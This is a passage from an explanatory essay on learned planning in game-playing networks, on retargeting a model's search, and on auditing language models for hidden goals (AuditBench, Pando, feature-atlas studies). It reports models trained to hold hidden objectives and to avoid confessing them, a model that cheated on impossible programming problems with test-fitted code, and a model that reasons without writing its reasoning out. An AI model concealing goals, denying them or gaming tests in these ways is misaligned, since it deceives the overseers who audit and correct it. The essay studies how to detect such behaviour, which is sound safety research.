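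Another commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as an example. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging who is winning would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. One reply was that such specialized systems don't pose most of the risk. The commenter still expected specialized systems to have a large advantage over retargeted ones, an advantage that would matter even under moderate competition.

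The first critic also asked what developers should retarget if the model uses search as a subroutine for many subgoals. An agent planning a trip might run one search for a flight and another for a hotel, and fixing the same goal for both would make the agent useless. Wentworth answered that developers should retarget only the outermost search, the one for the whole trip, and let the model keep setting its own subgoals. The critic accepted that a model could work this way and saw no strong reason retargeting would fail on it, but still expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training. Researchers haven't found nested searches like these in the mouse or the Sokoban agent, so the evidence from those agents can't resolve the disagreement.

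The critic's other objection is that retargeting requires developers to find the search and understand its input, whereas other safety methods can use imperfect tools that reveal much less. In debate, where AI systems argue in front of a judge, one system could point out that its opponent's activations relate to making pathogens, even if nobody knew where the opponent's search was.

A different commenter suggested that developers could use tools that detect a search and identify its target, even if the tools can't change that target. Developers could adjust the training, start again and check the new target. However, repeating this until the target looks right could select models whose goals the tools misidentify.

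### Ruling out other search

Accurate predictions don't show that an inspector has found all the planning in a network. Suppose the known channels predict an agent's behavior perfectly except in one level out of 10,000, where a second process takes over. A test on 1,000 random levels has about a 10% chance of including such a level. Even if it did, the inspector might dismiss a single failed prediction as noise.

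The studied networks could still contain much that nobody has discovered. In the Sokoban agent, 21 channels still have no clear label. In a forum post about the chess work by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner writes that the team never followed up many of its observations. One observation, left out of the paper, was that an attention head seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the explanations of Claude's behavior by Lindsey's team hold only for the prompts studied, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input. To rule out hidden planning, an inspector needs an explanation that covers every input and all the weights. The Sokoban analysis is based on weights but is only partial.

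The inspector would also need to know what a search could look like, because a search doesn't have to list complete plans. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, gives the example of planning a shopping trip. A person might find a free slot in their calendar, pick the store nearest to where they will be, and leave the exact route for later.

### Is a small planner useful for safety?

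Jenner considers the chess results only mildly useful for AI safety, for several reasons. One is that look-ahead was surprisingly easy to find without understanding much about how Leela works. Jenner had expected finding it to go together with understanding the network, and doubts that a vague understanding of a network's algorithms would be directly useful for safety. If researchers only want to locate the parts that matter for safety, probes may do that more easily.

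Another reason is that the usual safety arguments about learned search concern a compact objective that someone could read or replace, and Jenner doubts that Leela has one. In the interview with Filan, Jenner added that chess is an unusually clean setting and that planning in a language model may look quite different. Jenner still thinks general methods for detecting and locating internal planning would be valuable, and that the chess work could be a first step.

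FAR.AI, the research organization behind the Sokoban analysis, is more optimistic. Its page for the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues calls the network an "excellent model organism" for learned planning. A model organism is a simple case that researchers study to learn about harder ones, as biologists do with fruit flies. In the longer term, the team aims to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals and modify them.

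The two positions are closer than they seem, because Jenner also wanted a model organism, though this accounted for only about 10% of the motivation for the project. Leela is a poor one because nobody can yet describe its algorithm in detail. The Sokoban agent is better suited, since researchers know much of how it plans and can test new tools on it. If a tool meant to detect search misses it in this agent, the tool is probably no good, though a tool that finds it might still fail on a language model. The agent is also of limited use for practicing goal replacement, because so much of its goal is built into its weights.

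### What made these networks readable

Several features of the games made inspection much easier, and a language-model agent lacks most of them.

| What helped | In the game-playing networks | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Activations that line up with the board | A channel can show where the cheese is | Activations follow the order of the text |
| Known rules | Researchers could define a box's next direction for every square | Many tasks have no complete set of rules |
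| A known correct plan | Each chess puzzle came with its best line | Many tasks have several good plans and no answer key |
| Few enough parts to label by hand | The Sokoban team inspected 96 channels | The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features |

Arghal and colleagues gave their language model a task whose rules and correct routes were known, and wrote each square of the grid as one token. The model's internal map of the grid was still hard to read. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares, compared with 75.7% for a nonlinear probe.

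The amount of labeling is also a problem. If a person needed ten minutes per part, labeling the Sokoban agent's 96 channels would take 16 hours, while labeling 30 million features would take about 2,500 working years. Programs can do some of the labeling, but they make mistakes, as the program that labeled the Sokoban channels did.

One advantage of a language model is that an inspector can ask it questions. Tools for examining its internals therefore have to reveal more than good questioning does.

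### Auditing language models for hidden goals

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 56 versions of an open language model. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator then questioned each version, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

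Using conversation alone, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit. On versions with stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than without them.

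Internal tools can help an investigator find hidden behavior, but they may reveal only its subject. In one group of models that were secretly hostile to AI regulation, the investigator discovered the hostility in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fit only the test cases. The autoencoder's features revealed the format of programming problems but not what the model did with them, and the investigator asked generic questions about coding and didn't find the cheating.

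In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such failures. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules about ten facts. One rule might be to approve a request only if logging is off and the risk is high. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it. An AI system then saw ten of a model's answers and had to predict others.

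When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, methods that estimate how strongly each fact influences the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the less useful tools mostly reflected which facts were present and their values, not which facts determined the answer. In the same way, a probe can decode information that the network doesn't use.

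*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a much better result. The researchers added small sets of weights to two models to give them hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. They subtracted the activity that features shared with reference models could explain, then looked for patterns in the rest. Suppressing these patterns reduced the planted behavior from 100% to 0% of the test answers. But the researchers had looked for the patterns in transcripts where the models already showed the behavior, and none of the reference models had the objective. An inspector looking for an unknown goal would have neither advantage.

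Planted goals may also differ from goals that develop in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can depend heavily on how researchers planted a behavior, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models may be easier to audit than models in which a problem emerged more diffusely.

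Major AI companies have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its shift toward more immediate problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team now concentrates on catching misbehavior that models don't reveal in their written reasoning and on finding out why particular incidents happened. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of this, inspectors will have to rely more on internal evidence, even though they can't yet use it to rule out a hidden goal.
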